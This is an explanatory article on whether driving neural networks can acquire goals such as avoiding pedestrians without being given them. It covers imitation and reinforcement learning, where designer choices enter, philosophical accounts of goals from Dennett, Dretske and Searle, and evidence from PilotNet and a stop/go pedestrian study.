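# Can neural networks learn goals such as avoiding pedestrians without being given them?

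## How does a neural network learn to drive, and what is disputed?

A driving network is a computer program that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into steering and speed. Programmers give it a large set of adjustable numbers rather than rules for driving, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs suit the road. Engineers call the trained network a policy. Its input at any moment is called its observation, which may be camera images or a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, depending on the system.

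A car controlled by such a policy might brake when a person steps off the kerb, even though no programmer wrote a rule about people and the policy contains only numbers. The network may have come to represent people and pursue the goal of avoiding them, or it may only be carrying out an objective that a designer supplied, perhaps indirectly. Both explanations fit this scene, but they have different implications when the designer leaves out a goal. A network that has only the goals it was given will lack the omitted one, whereas a network that can learn what matters in a task may acquire that goal anyway, or a slightly different one.

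### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Everything the network has learned is stored in the weights and constants. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that learned to make a two-seater electric car follow a lane. It had four layers that scanned a camera image for patterns, then one layer of eight units, then the steering and speed commands.

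Even a single unit can serve as a policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets an exercise about an agent that measures the width $x$ of a gap ahead and then either jumps or walks. Its probability of jumping is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+b)}}$$

with weight $w = 1$ and constant $b = -2$. At a width of 3 the agent jumps with probability 0.73, and at a width of 1 with probability 0.27. So it tends to jump wide gaps and walk over narrow ones, although neither the 1 nor the −2, taken alone, has anything to do with gaps.

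Training needs a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. This is the loss. For every weight one can calculate how much the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and the full list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then calculates the slopes again:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

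Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training is slow if the rate is very small, and steps overshoot the minimum if it is large.

### Copying drivers, or learning by trial and error

The training signal is the standard used to measure the network's errors. In imitation learning, it is a recording of human driving that pairs each moment's observation with the action the human took. The network produces an action from the observation, the loss compares it with the human's action, and gradient descent reduces the difference. For a steering angle, the loss is commonly the squared difference. For a choice between separate actions, it is $-\ln$ of the probability that the network gave to the human's choice. If the human braked and the network gave braking a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. With two possible actions,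 one gradient descent step on the scores that determine their probabilities, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises the probability of braking to 0.525 and lowers the loss to 0.64.

*End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy logged driving, as supervised learning that minimises the difference between the agent's actions and the expert's. The loss measures only this difference, and the log does not include the reason for braking. Behaviour cloning is still the dominant way to train networks that drive directly from sensor data, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). Its well-known weakness is that logs of ordinary driving contain few unusual situations. A small error takes the car into a situation missing from the log, where the network drives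 worse, and the errors compound.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own driving instead of a recording. Its actions include some randomness so that it tries alternatives. After each step, the training program computes a reward using rules the designer chose. When a run, called an episode, ends, the program adds up the rewards that followed each action, usually giving later rewards less weight. This total is the action's return. The program then updates the policy to make actions with high returns more likely and actions with low returns less likely. Many versions also train a value network to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation.

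Most reinforcement learning work on driving has been done in simulators, because it needs a lot of experience and a safe place to collect it. But Kendall and colleagues trained a policy on a real car, along 250 metres of road. They rewarded the policy for forward speed and ended each episode when the safety driver took over, so the value of a situation was the average distance the car would travel from there before an infraction.

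The two methods can also be combined. Rowe and colleagues first train a small teacher policy by self-play, which is reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy control the other road users. The teacher's reward includes terms for collisions, leaving the road and comfort. A larger network that works from images then learns to imitate the teacher and never receives a reward. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator, the larger network scored 38.5, against 35.7 and 38.1 for two versions of the same architecture that had learned from human trajectories. Human recordings are therefore not necessary, at least in simulation, though this method needed a reward to train the teacher.

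### One update in numbers

Take a policy with two actions, brake and continue, and one situation, a person in the lane. Each action has a score $h$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{brake}) = \frac{e^{h_{\text{brake}}}}{e^{h_{\text{brake}}}+e^{h_{\text{continue}}}}$$

Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. Braking gives a return of 0. Continuing hits the person and gives a return of −10.

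REINFORCE, the basic algorithm in Santana, multiplies the return by the gradient of the log probability of the action taken. If the policy brakes, the return is 0 and nothing changes. If it continues, the gradient is +0.5 on the score for continuing and −0.5 on the score for braking, and multiplying by the return of −10 gives −5 and +5. Each case occurs half the time, so the average gradients are −2.5 on the score for continuing and +2.5 on the score for braking.

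More return is better, so the step goes up the gradient this time. At a learning rate of 0.1 the scores become +0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of braking rises to

$$\frac{e^{0.25}}{e^{0.25}+e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.62$$

A second average update brings it to about 0.73 and ten bring it to about 0.94. It never quite reaches 1.

This average depends only on the difference between the two returns. A reward of +10 for braking and 0 for the collision would have produced the same +2.5 and −2.5, so no one could tell from these scores which set of rewards the designer had written.

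A real network computes its scores from weights that it uses in every situation, so an update made in one situation can also change the scores in others. In Santana's gap example, one rewarded jump at a width of 3 raises the probability of jumping at that width from 0.73 to 0.78. The new weight and constant also raise the probability at a width of 2, from 0.50 to about 0.55, although the agent met no gap of that width. Because updates carry over in this way, a driving policy can brake for a person who appears nowhere in its training, but it might also brake for a cardboard cut-out.

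The policy needs the −10 only during training. The number is not part of the policy's observation, so an engineer could delete the code that computes it once training ends. Training leaves a set of weights that makes braking likely when the camera image looks a certain way. In one partial exception, Rowe and colleagues randomly vary the importance of each reward term between simulated agents and give those settings to the teacher policy as an input, so that one network can drive cautiously or aggressively. Even this policy receives only the settings, not the reward it is earning. "The network maximises reward" is therefore a fair description of the training procedure, but whether it also describes the aim of the finished policy is a separate dispute.

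### Where a designer's choice can enter

The reward is the obvious place to look for a designer's intentions, but there are at least five others.

- Observations. Kendall and colleagues gave their policy a single camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle. The simulator of Rowe and colleagues draws vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists as plain boxes, and somebody had to decide that pedestrians belong in the drawing.
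- Data, meaning the drives in the log or the situations that the training runs produce. On Kendall and colleagues' test road other drivers sometimes wanted to get past. The team stopped the episode and restored the model to its earlier state, so those encounters left no trace in the weights.
- Labels. An annotator may have drawn a box around every pedestrian in the training images and typed the word. In imitation learning the recorded action serves as the label.
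- Reward. It need not be a formula that someone typed. Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, used a method that works backward from driving behaviour to a reward that would account for it, and their simulated car then drove without collisions after a few rounds of learning. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016) a separate network learns the reward from human instructions. The content still comes from outside the policy in both cases.
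- The rule that ends an episode. CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, pays +1 for every time step whatever the pole is doing. The policy learns to keep the pole up only because the episode stops when the pole tips too far, and the payments stop with it.
- The tests that decide which model to keep. Kendall and colleagues went on training until the reward in test runs stopped rising. The evaluation in *DriverGym* (2021), a training environment for driving policies, includes collision checks. A policy that copied recorded driving scored 12.5 on front collisions, where lower is better, and one that also trained on perturbed trajectories scored 9. Both losses measured only distance from the recorded path. An engineer who keeps the second policy because of that difference has nonetheless selected for avoiding collisions.

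"Nobody specified it" can therefore mean several things, and such a claim is hard to assess until one knows which is meant. Kendall and colleagues' reward did not mention lanes, but a human ended the episode whenever the car left its lane and could not recover, so it would be a stretch to conclude that the car discovered lane-keeping for itself. Crashes often affect training in the same indirect way. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that they cut short the distance covered, so a policy that maximises future reward avoids them without any explicit penalty. The image-based network of Rowe and colleagues is a harder case. Its own training used no reward and no human trajectories, but it copied a teacher whose reward contained a collision term, so the penalty still influenced it indirectly.

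### Three positions

One position is that the network only optimises what it was given. Every change to the weights in the update above came from a return that somebody defined, and imitation learning differs only in that the target is a recording. Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, a 2016 blog post that Scott Alexander labelled uninformed speculation, contains an early version of the disagreement. In what he calls the engineer's perspective, a neural network is a tool for sorting things into categories, so any wanting has to come from another part of the system. A reader named Adam argued in the comments that this kind of learning needs either many labelled examples or a domain that programmers can fully specify, including how the world behaves and what counts as reward. Specifying how the world behaves was not necessary for Kendall and colleagues'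 algorithm, which learned without a model of how the car or the road would respond. But the core of Adam's objection holds, because the algorithm still needed a reward and a person to end the episodes.

Others hold that the network forms its own representation of what matters, meaning a pattern of activity that carries information about something in the scene. They argue that a network cannot reliably brake for people, in all their shapes and clothes, unless something inside it responds to people, whether or not anyone gave it the word. Alexander takes a biologist's perspective and goes further, arguing that because perception and motivation in animals run on similar cells and probably share an origin, networks that are good at categories might need only slight changes to have something like desires. The weak step is from perception to motivation, because a network could have very good information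 about where people are and not use it, or use it badly. How much of this counts as understanding depends on which tests one accepts.

The remaining position is that the training signal shapes the network's goals without fully determining them. Alexander's post illustrates this with an example, although he uses it to make a point about categories. A dog barks on command and gets a treat. The treat might have been for barking at that word, for barking whenever the owner speaks, for barking at all, or for standing nearby. The reward is the same under each interpretation, and the dog has to settle on one. Similarly, if a driving policy lost 10 points for each person it hit, its training record fits "avoid people" and may fit "avoid upright things that move at walking pace" just as well.

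Suppose a car trained only around pedestrians who walk encounters someone in a wheelchair. On the first view, almost the only question is what the objective and the training data constrained. Someone who holds the second view would expect the car to brake, provided that the network's internal category of pedestrians includes people who are seated. On the third view, the penalty alone does not determine whether the car brakes, because a policy with a perfect training score could brake or keep going.

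## What would count as a network's own understanding of a goal?

People who say that a driving network understands it should avoid pedestrians may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the network represents pedestrians. A stronger claim is that it treats hitting them as bad, meaning that it ranks outcomes in which the car hits someone below other outcomes, and this ranking affects how it drives. The strongest claim is that it keeps trying to avoid pedestrians as circumstances change, so that when one way of avoiding them stops working, it uses another.

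A network can represent pedestrians without having the goal of avoiding them. In a simulator where cars pass through people, training might reward progress and penalise running red lights. A crowd stepping off the kerb is good evidence that the light ahead is red, so a policy could well learn to track crowds. It would then stop at crossings but drive straight through a lone jaywalker, who is not good evidence of a red light.

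Suppose the people are now solid, hitting them carries a penalty, and the car trains on dry roads where full braking always stops it in time. The value network learns to give low estimates to situations with a person close ahead, and the policy learns to brake. On ice, the same policy may keep braking as the car slides, even though the next lane is empty. The car has learned to rate collisions as bad, but it has learned only one response to them. *The Road to Wanting*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a similar gap in thermostats. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the thermostat keeps running the heater, because it can't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from outcomes. A car that pursued the goal of avoiding people would need some of those abilities, or training varied enough to give it a ready response for ice.

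### Four tests

The obvious test is to put the car in a situation that training did not contain, such as the earlier example of the wheelchair user. If the car brakes, it has not merely memorised images of people on foot, and "avoid upright things that move at walking pace" becomes a worse description of what it learned. But a policy that brakes for any large object would pass too. To tell whether the goal is to avoid people or to avoid large objects, a tester needs a scene where the two goals require different actions, such as one with a person on one side, a large empty box on the other and no time to stop. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a car that hits the wheelchair user may lack the goal, or it may have the goal and have failed to detect the person.

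Researchers can also look inside. They run the network on several thousand scenes, some with pedestrians, and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers $a$. Then they fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that outputs

$$p(\text{pedestrian}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot a + c)}}$$

where $v$ is a list of weights and $c$ is a constant. If the probe is accurate on fresh scenes, the layer carries information about pedestrians. That alone does not establish much. The camera image contains the same information and even an untrained network passes some of it along, so the probe should do better on the trained network than on an untrained copy. The category also comes from the researchers, who decided which scenes to mark as containing a pedestrian. And the rest of the network may ignore whatever the probe reads.

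To find out whether the policy uses the information, researchers can change the activity and see what the car does. One such intervention removes the part of $a$ that lies along the probe's weights:

$$a' = a - \frac{v\cdot a}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

Now $v\cdot a' = 0$ in every scene, so the probe's output is the same whether or not anyone is there. If the car still stops at red lights but no longer brakes for people, the missing information helped cause the braking. If nothing changes, the network may hold the same information in another form. If the car starts to swerve at random, the intervention may have damaged the network. Even the first result shows only that information about people affects braking. That would also be true of a policy that doesn't rank outcomes and only uses the information to guess what a human driver would do.

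The remaining test is to change the reward or switch it off. Switching it off has no effect on a finished policy, because the reward was never among its inputs, so the policy's persistence is not evidence of a goal. Continued training gives little more evidence. Ten updates taught the two-action policy of the earlier example to brake with a probability of 0.94. If the designer now sets every reward to 0, the policy stays at 0.94, but only because the updates have stopped. If the designer instead gives +10 for hitting the person and 0 for braking, the average updates reverse, and after twelve of them the policy is more likely to continue than to brake. This does not show that it lacked the goal before, since a procedure strong enough to instil a goal can presumably remove one. Persistence becomes informative when the circumstances change as well. A policy that still avoids people when it gets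 no reward and its usual manoeuvre is blocked has something that functions as a goal.

### Dennett: the car as a predictable agent

How one interprets these results depends on what one thinks beliefs and desires are. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to have them is to be predictable in a certain way. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it is designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

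A passenger cannot predict what the car will do by working through every weight in the policy. The design stance also helps little, because training arranged the network's inner workings and no engineer has a plan of them. But the passenger can reason that the car wants to reach the station without hitting anyone and has just registered a ball rolling out from behind a van, so it will slow down. Dennett holds that if predictions like this reliably come true across a wide range of situations, the car really has the belief and the desire, because there is nothing more to having them.

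This view can seem to attribute goals far too easily. Dennett himself raises the example of a lectern that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes a similar point in the comments on Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), where he notes that even a screwdriver can be described as perfectly maximising the transfer of rotational force. Dennett replies that the lectern's supposed desires add no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would do nothing and chose the desires to fit. By the same standard, "it wants to avoid people" has to correctly predict things about the car that "it brakes when a person is ahead" does not. On the icy road, it predicts that the car will swerve into the empty lane, but the car doesn't, so Dennett's view offers little reason to attribute the goal to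 that car.

A harder objection is that having goals now seems to depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict people from physics alone, and asked whether people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many finger movements and vocal vibrations, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. Similarly, someone who calculated every brake pressure from the network's weights would predict each stop, but could miss that stopping, steering round and waiting are interchangeable ways to get the same result. Whether they are interchangeable for this car depends on the car, not on who is observing it.

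Dennett also thinks that meaning comes in degrees. A thermostat's states are barely about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. A thermostat that also had vision, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuels would suit fewer other jobs. An emergency brake with one distance sensor is close to the simple thermostat, since it could just as well control a lift door. A policy that adjusts to the weather, its own speed and the direction a pedestrian is facing could not, and its internal states are about people and traffic to a greater degree. Dennett sees no point on this scale where real representation begins. He also accepts that two interpretations can work about equally well, with no further fact about which is correct. On this view, if "avoid people" and "avoid upright things that move at walking pace" predicted a car's behaviour equally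 well everywhere, it would be pointless to ask which goal the car really had.

### Dretske: what learning gives a state to do

Prediction leaves out how the car came to behave as it does. Fred Dretske made that history central, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions from Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and related articles. For an internal state to have the function of indicating some feature of the environment, it must correlate with that feature, and the system must learn, partly because of the correlation, to produce a certain kind of output when it is in that state. A bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty links pecking to the visual state that correlates with red pellets. That state then has the function of indicating red pellets.

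In the car, some units might respond slightly more to moving legs than to lamp posts early in training. Because their activity correlates with the presence of people, braking when they are active leads to a higher return, so gradient descent strengthens their connection to the brake. By Dretske's standard, this pattern of activity then has a function of its own. *The Nature of Consciousness* reports that he contrasts such patterns with gauges, which are causally related to what they indicate but get their function from people. If the car brakes for a cardboard cut-out, the pattern has failed to perform the function it acquired through learning, whatever the engineers intended.

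It is less clear what that job is. Dretske's account belongs to a family of theories in which, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a representation represents depends on what something was selected for. If everyone in the training data walked upright, learning could not select for detecting people rather than upright moving things. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory. The best reply for the car is that more varied training narrows down what its representation could be about. Once the data include wheelchair users, uprightness correlates less well with the need to brake. The content would then be only as precise as the training made it, which is less precise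 than Dretske wanted but may be true of these networks.

Dennett has asked why the link must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin answers that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He adds that an agent perhaps needs some independence from its designers' knowledge, but admits that the learning requirement needs more defence. Under that requirement, a hand-written braking program that behaved exactly like the trained policy would have no function of its own in Dretske's sense.

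Butlin himself argues that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of its activity correlates with pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserved the link between that pattern and the output because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, even though it does not pursue any goal. So Butlin requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, which means it must respond to how outputs change later inputs and promote success over a whole episode.

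Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, has this sensitivity. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from action $a$ in situation $s$, and after each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $s'$ is the new situation and $a'$ is the best action there. Suppose a car keeps its speed as it approaches a parked van, and its estimate for doing so is 0. Nothing bad happens at that step, so $R$ is 0. But the car is now beside the van at a speed where even the best action has an estimated value of −8, because people sometimes step out. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the difference is −7.2, and the estimate for keeping speed falls. After enough such steps the car slows down before the van because of what slowing makes possible later.

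This amendment has some odd results. The two-action policy is not an agent, even though it learned from rewards, because it faces a single situation and its actions never affect what it faces next. A network that learns to mimic a reinforcement learning agent by supervised learning is not an agent either. In Rowe and colleagues' work, the self-play teacher would qualify, but the image-based network that copied it would not, however similarly they drove. A policy that engineers have frozen after reinforcement learning still qualifies, because its history explains its actions.

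Butlin's reason is that instrumental value affects the mimic only through the origin of its training data. That is a defensible way to use the word "agent", but it is not much use for judging whether a car will avoid pedestrians. Two cars could respond identically to every person on every road, yet one could count as an agent and the other not. If the worry is what happens when a designer leaves something out, what matters is how the car is now disposed to act, and its history is evidence about that.

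### Knowing a great deal and preferring nothing

The distinction explains how a network could know a lot about pedestrians without having any preference about them. Suppose engineers train one on dashcam video to predict the next few seconds. To predict well, it has to carry information about where people are, which way they are looking and who is about to cross. If it gives a collision a probability of 0.9 and the collision happens, the logarithmic loss from the earlier braking example is 0.105. The loss is the same when a near miss given that probability happens, so the training does not rank one outcome above the other. The network's predictions also do not change the video, so it cannot learn to bring about the outcomes it predicts.

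Butlin makes the same kind of argument about language models trained only to predict the next word. He does not count them as agents, but he calls the ability to predict the consequences of actions a crucial step along one route to agency. The network would also need a way to evaluate predicted futures and use that evaluation to choose actions. An engineer could add a rule that scores every predicted collision at −10 and selects the action with the highest total score. The car would then use knowledge it had acquired without any such goal to avoid people, but the engineer would have supplied the penalty for collisions.

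More intelligence does not supply the missing preference by itself either. According to well-known arguments, others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, but Shah points out that these arguments apply only to something that already has preferences. A very intelligent system could act without pursuing any goal. He still expects that developers would probably build goal-directed systems for economic efficiency.

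### Searle: borrowed meaning

John Searle would think it a mistake to describe a pattern as being about something. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching one set of shapes with another. He follows the rules so well that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

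Searle also considers a robot with a television camera and motors, which is closer to the braking car. A person inside the car's computer would receive lists of numbers, multiply and add as the rulebook directs, and send out two numbers. The car would stop for a child without the person knowing that there is a car. He concludes that the symbols mean nothing to the program, and that any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use the machine. He says that his own car and adding machine also understand nothing.

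One common reply is that the person is only a component, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in their head and still understand nothing. He also notes that adding cameras and motors to make a robot concedes that cognition is more than handling symbols, because it brings in causal relations with the world. Those relations are what matter on Dretske's account, and they provide a better reply for a learned network. No programmer decided that a particular pattern in a middle layer would stand for people. The pattern became connected to the brake because it occurred when people were in front of the camera, so its meaning does not seem to be borrowed from anyone.

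Searle could respond that the person in the room might also carry out the weight updates and still understand no more. The two sides then reach an impasse because they disagree about whether the right causal history is enough for meaning. Searle may be right about the word "understanding", but he allows that a machine could match human abilities without understanding anything. So even if his argument shows that a car doesn't grasp what a person is, we can't use it to predict how the car will drive around people.

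### Whose goal is it?

If a goal were a network's own only when nobody supplied its source, neither trained networks nor animals would have goals of their own. A training signal drives every change to a trained network's weights, and a dog did not choose that burns should hurt. Dennett says evolution designed people to want what they ought to want, and his list of basic desires includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. A child who learns to keep away from the stove learns it from a signal she did not choose, and few people would deny that the aversion is hers.

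A sceptic can answer that evolution is not a person, whereas the designer who wrote "collision = −10" had a goal in mind. Shah, replying to a reader, says that the goal of a goal-directed system has to come from somewhere, which means it comes from humans. That human origin matters for responsibility, because somebody is to blame if the collision term is missing. It is harder to see why it should change what the network has once it is trained, since an identical penalty produced by an accident in the code would lead to identical weights.

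The comparison with animals gives a better reason for doubt. A hot stove hurts an adult as it hurt her when she was a child, so pain can keep correcting her behaviour throughout her life. A driving policy usually stops receiving rewards when training ends, so if it starts to drive badly on an unfamiliar road, the car may have no way to detect the problem. This suggests that a goal is the network's own to the extent that the network contains what it needs to pursue the goal without the designer. This standard is more useful than asking whether the designer supplied the goal. By this standard, a network's own goal can also differ from the one the designer intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

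Some researchers use rewards that do not mention the task at all, and call them intrinsic. In a common form of curiosity reward, a second network predicts the next observation and the policy earns the size of its error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $o_{t+1}$ is what the car then observes. If the second network predicted only a pedestrian's speed, and predicted 1.2 metres per second, the policy would get a reward of 0 when the pedestrian walked at that speed and 3.24 when they broke into a run at 3 metres per second. A designer wrote this formula, chose what the second network predicts and decided how much surprise should count against any other reward. The reward can still look like the network's own interest, because it depends on what the system has already learned. The formula contains nothing about harm. A pedestrian who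 leaps away from the bumper is harder to predict than one who has plenty of room, so a car that received only this reward would learn a good deal about pedestrians and might learn to drive at them.

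## What do driving networks represent that nobody labelled?

A network that learns to drive from recordings or rewards can form a feature for pedestrians without ever receiving the word "pedestrian". This feature is a unit or a pattern of units that is more active when a pedestrian is in view. Gradient descent strengthens any response to people that helps the network match the driver's braking, as in the earlier example of units that respond to moving legs.

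### How an unlabelled feature grows

Suppose a network outputs a braking level, and the human driver's level is 1 when a person is in the way and 0 when the road is clear. Each case makes up half of the training data. The starting weights happen to give one unit in a middle layer an activity of 0.6 when a person is there and 0.4 when nobody is. The braking output is $wa + b$, where $a$ is this activity, and it starts with $w = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. The car therefore always brakes at 0.5, which is 0.5 too little when a person is in the way and 0.5 too much when the road is clear.

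If the loss is the squared difference, the slope for $w$, averaged over the two cases, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-2(0.5)(0.6) - 2(-0.5)(0.4)\right] = -0.1$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 0.01. If the unit had the same activity in both cases, the slope would be 0 and $w$ would not move. Once $w$ is above 0, making the unit more active around people and less active elsewhere lowers the loss, so the weights that feed into the unit begin to change too. The gap between its activity around people, initially 0.6, and elsewhere, initially 0.4, widens. A wider gap makes the slope for $w$ steeper, and the feature grows until the braking errors are small.

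The only label here was the driver's braking. The same process would strengthen the network's response to anything else that often coincides with braking, such as zebra crossings. This is one way that networks trained to copy drivers learn false cues.

### When pedestrians rarely matter

People mattered half the time in that example, but on most roads they affect the right action far less often. Suppose they matter in 1 frame in 1,000. A network that ignores them has an error of 1.0 in those frames and 0.01 in all the others, so its average loss is

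$$0.001 \times 1.0 + 0.999 \times 0.01 = 0.00100 + 0.00999 = 0.01099$$

A perfect pedestrian feature can remove only about 9% of this error. Reducing the steering error in ordinary frames from 0.01 to 0.009 would remove about the same amount, and nearly every frame helps the network learn to do that. Gradient descent also works on small batches of frames. With 512 frames in a batch, about 60% of batches would contain no frame in which a pedestrian matters.

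A large network that trains for long enough may well learn to reduce the loss by that 9%, but the less common cases are more worrying. If 1 in 100 of those pedestrians uses a wheelchair, then responding to wheelchair users as well would reduce the loss by only about 0.09%. A network could get nearly all of the improvement by learning a feature for upright walkers, and training would then put very little pressure on it to learn to respond to other pedestrians.

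These shares depend on designers' choices. If engineers oversampled the frames in which pedestrians matter until they made up 1 in 100, ignoring pedestrians would account for half of the loss. Designers also choose the error of 1.0. A loss that measures distance from the driver's action penalizes braking hard on an empty road as much as failing to brake for a child, but a designer who writes a reward can penalize failing to brake far more.

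### PilotNet's road edges

The best-known early case of unlabelled features in a driving network involves roads rather than people. In 2016, NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* described a network, later called PilotNet, that learned to steer from about 72 hours of recorded driving. It had nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable numbers. It took an image from one camera and produced a steering command, and it was trained to minimise the squared difference between its command and the human driver's. The engineers also trained it on shifted and rotated images, paired with steering commands that would return the car to the right position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another.

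When the engineers gave the network a picture of an unpaved road, activity in the first two layers traced the road's outline. A picture of a forest without a road produced mostly noise. Nobody had labelled road outlines, and NVIDIA concluded that the network had learned to detect useful road features on its own. That is probably right, but these activations are weak evidence by themselves. The road's edge is a strong line in the image, and an untrained network might also preserve some of it. NVIDIA's post doesn't compare the trained network with an untrained one.

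In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) used influence maps to find the parts of an image that determined PilotNet's steering. Each of PilotNet's five image-scanning layers produces many grids of activity, and each grid shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The team averaged the grids within each layer. They then enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two point by point, and repeated this through the lower layers until the map was the size of the original image. A spot on the final map is bright only if activity there is high in every layer.

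The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower parts of cars. On a road without painted lines, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge, and elsewhere they highlighted grass and bushes at the roadside. In one drive they highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the team knew, the training data included no such vehicle. The paper reports no pedestrians among the highlighted objects.

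The calculation that brightens these regions leaves out the three final layers, which turn the patterns into a command, so a bright region may not affect the steering. Bojarski and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they moved the bright regions and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways and left the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background, so the bright regions do control the steering.

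An influence map shows where the important things in an image are, but not what the network treats them as. The network might treat a row of parked cars as vehicles or only as the place where the drivable surface ends. Either way, the map would show the same bright patch, and moving the patch would change the steering in the same way. The maps therefore don't fully support the team's conclusion that PilotNet learned to recognise relevant objects. Telling the two possibilities apart would require a scene in which a car and a road edge call for different steering.

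In one image, the map did not highlight a crosswalk's nearly horizontal line. The team saw this as a strength of PilotNet. They were right about steering, since a crosswalk doesn't tell a driver which way to turn the wheel, but it is among the most useful things in the picture for a driver who may have to stop.

PilotNet could not have learned to stop for pedestrians. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that adaptive cruise control handled speed when the system first drove a car. NVIDIA had also discarded every training frame in which the driver was doing anything other than staying in the lane. If a driver braked for a pedestrian without turning the wheel, the training signal did not record it, so a pedestrian feature would have reduced the loss by close to 0% rather than 9%. The lack of pedestrians in the maps is therefore weak evidence about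 what such networks can learn. PilotNet also learned to rely on some things besides the road. Before a 2017 demonstration in Las Vegas, the fencing and banners around the track changed, and the car failed to stay in its lane until the team retrained it.

### A network that had to stop for people

A study from Google gave people a much larger role in training. In *Learning with Proxy Supervision for End-To-End Visual Learning*, Čermák and Angelova trained a network to answer "stop" or "go" from a street image, with respect to pedestrians and cyclists. Some versions also had the side task of marking a rectangle, or bounding box, around every pedestrian and cyclist. Both tasks shared the network's early layers, so the stop/go decision could use anything those layers learned from the side task.

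The team used two kinds of stop/go label. The first came from a rule that labelled an image "stop" if any person's bounding box overlapped a danger zone in the middle of the image. This produced about 1.5 million training images, cropped from 7,481 originals, with roughly one "stop" for every four "go". For the second, a person judged whether anyone in each original image was in danger, considering which way people were moving and whether they meant to cross.

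| Stop/go labels | Error with the box task | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2.99% | about 22% |
| Rule, after pretraining on boxes | 2.83% | 3.63% |
| Human judgement | 5.60% | 6.52% |
| Human judgement, after pretraining on boxes | 5.49% | 6.37% |

The 22% in the first row is a complete failure, because the network answered "go" to every image. The stop/go labels contained all the information it needed, and people mattered in about a fifth of the images, so rarity was not the problem. Training got stuck because, as the toy example suggests, the slopes are tiny when no unit yet responds much to people, and the weights easily settle at "always go". Adding boxes for only 10% of the images was enough to prevent this.

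This could be taken as proof that a network has to be told what a person is. The human-judged labels give a different result. There, a network that had never received a single box was wrong 6.52% of the time, and since "go" outnumbered "stop" by about five to one, answering "go" to everything would have been wrong about 17% of the time. It had evidently learned something useful about when people are in danger, and boxes improved it by less than one percentage point. When Čermák and Angelova added a connection that carried information from earlier layers directly to the decision, the errors fell to 2.89% with the box task and 3.20% without it, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. (Both of those networks had already pretrained on boxes.)

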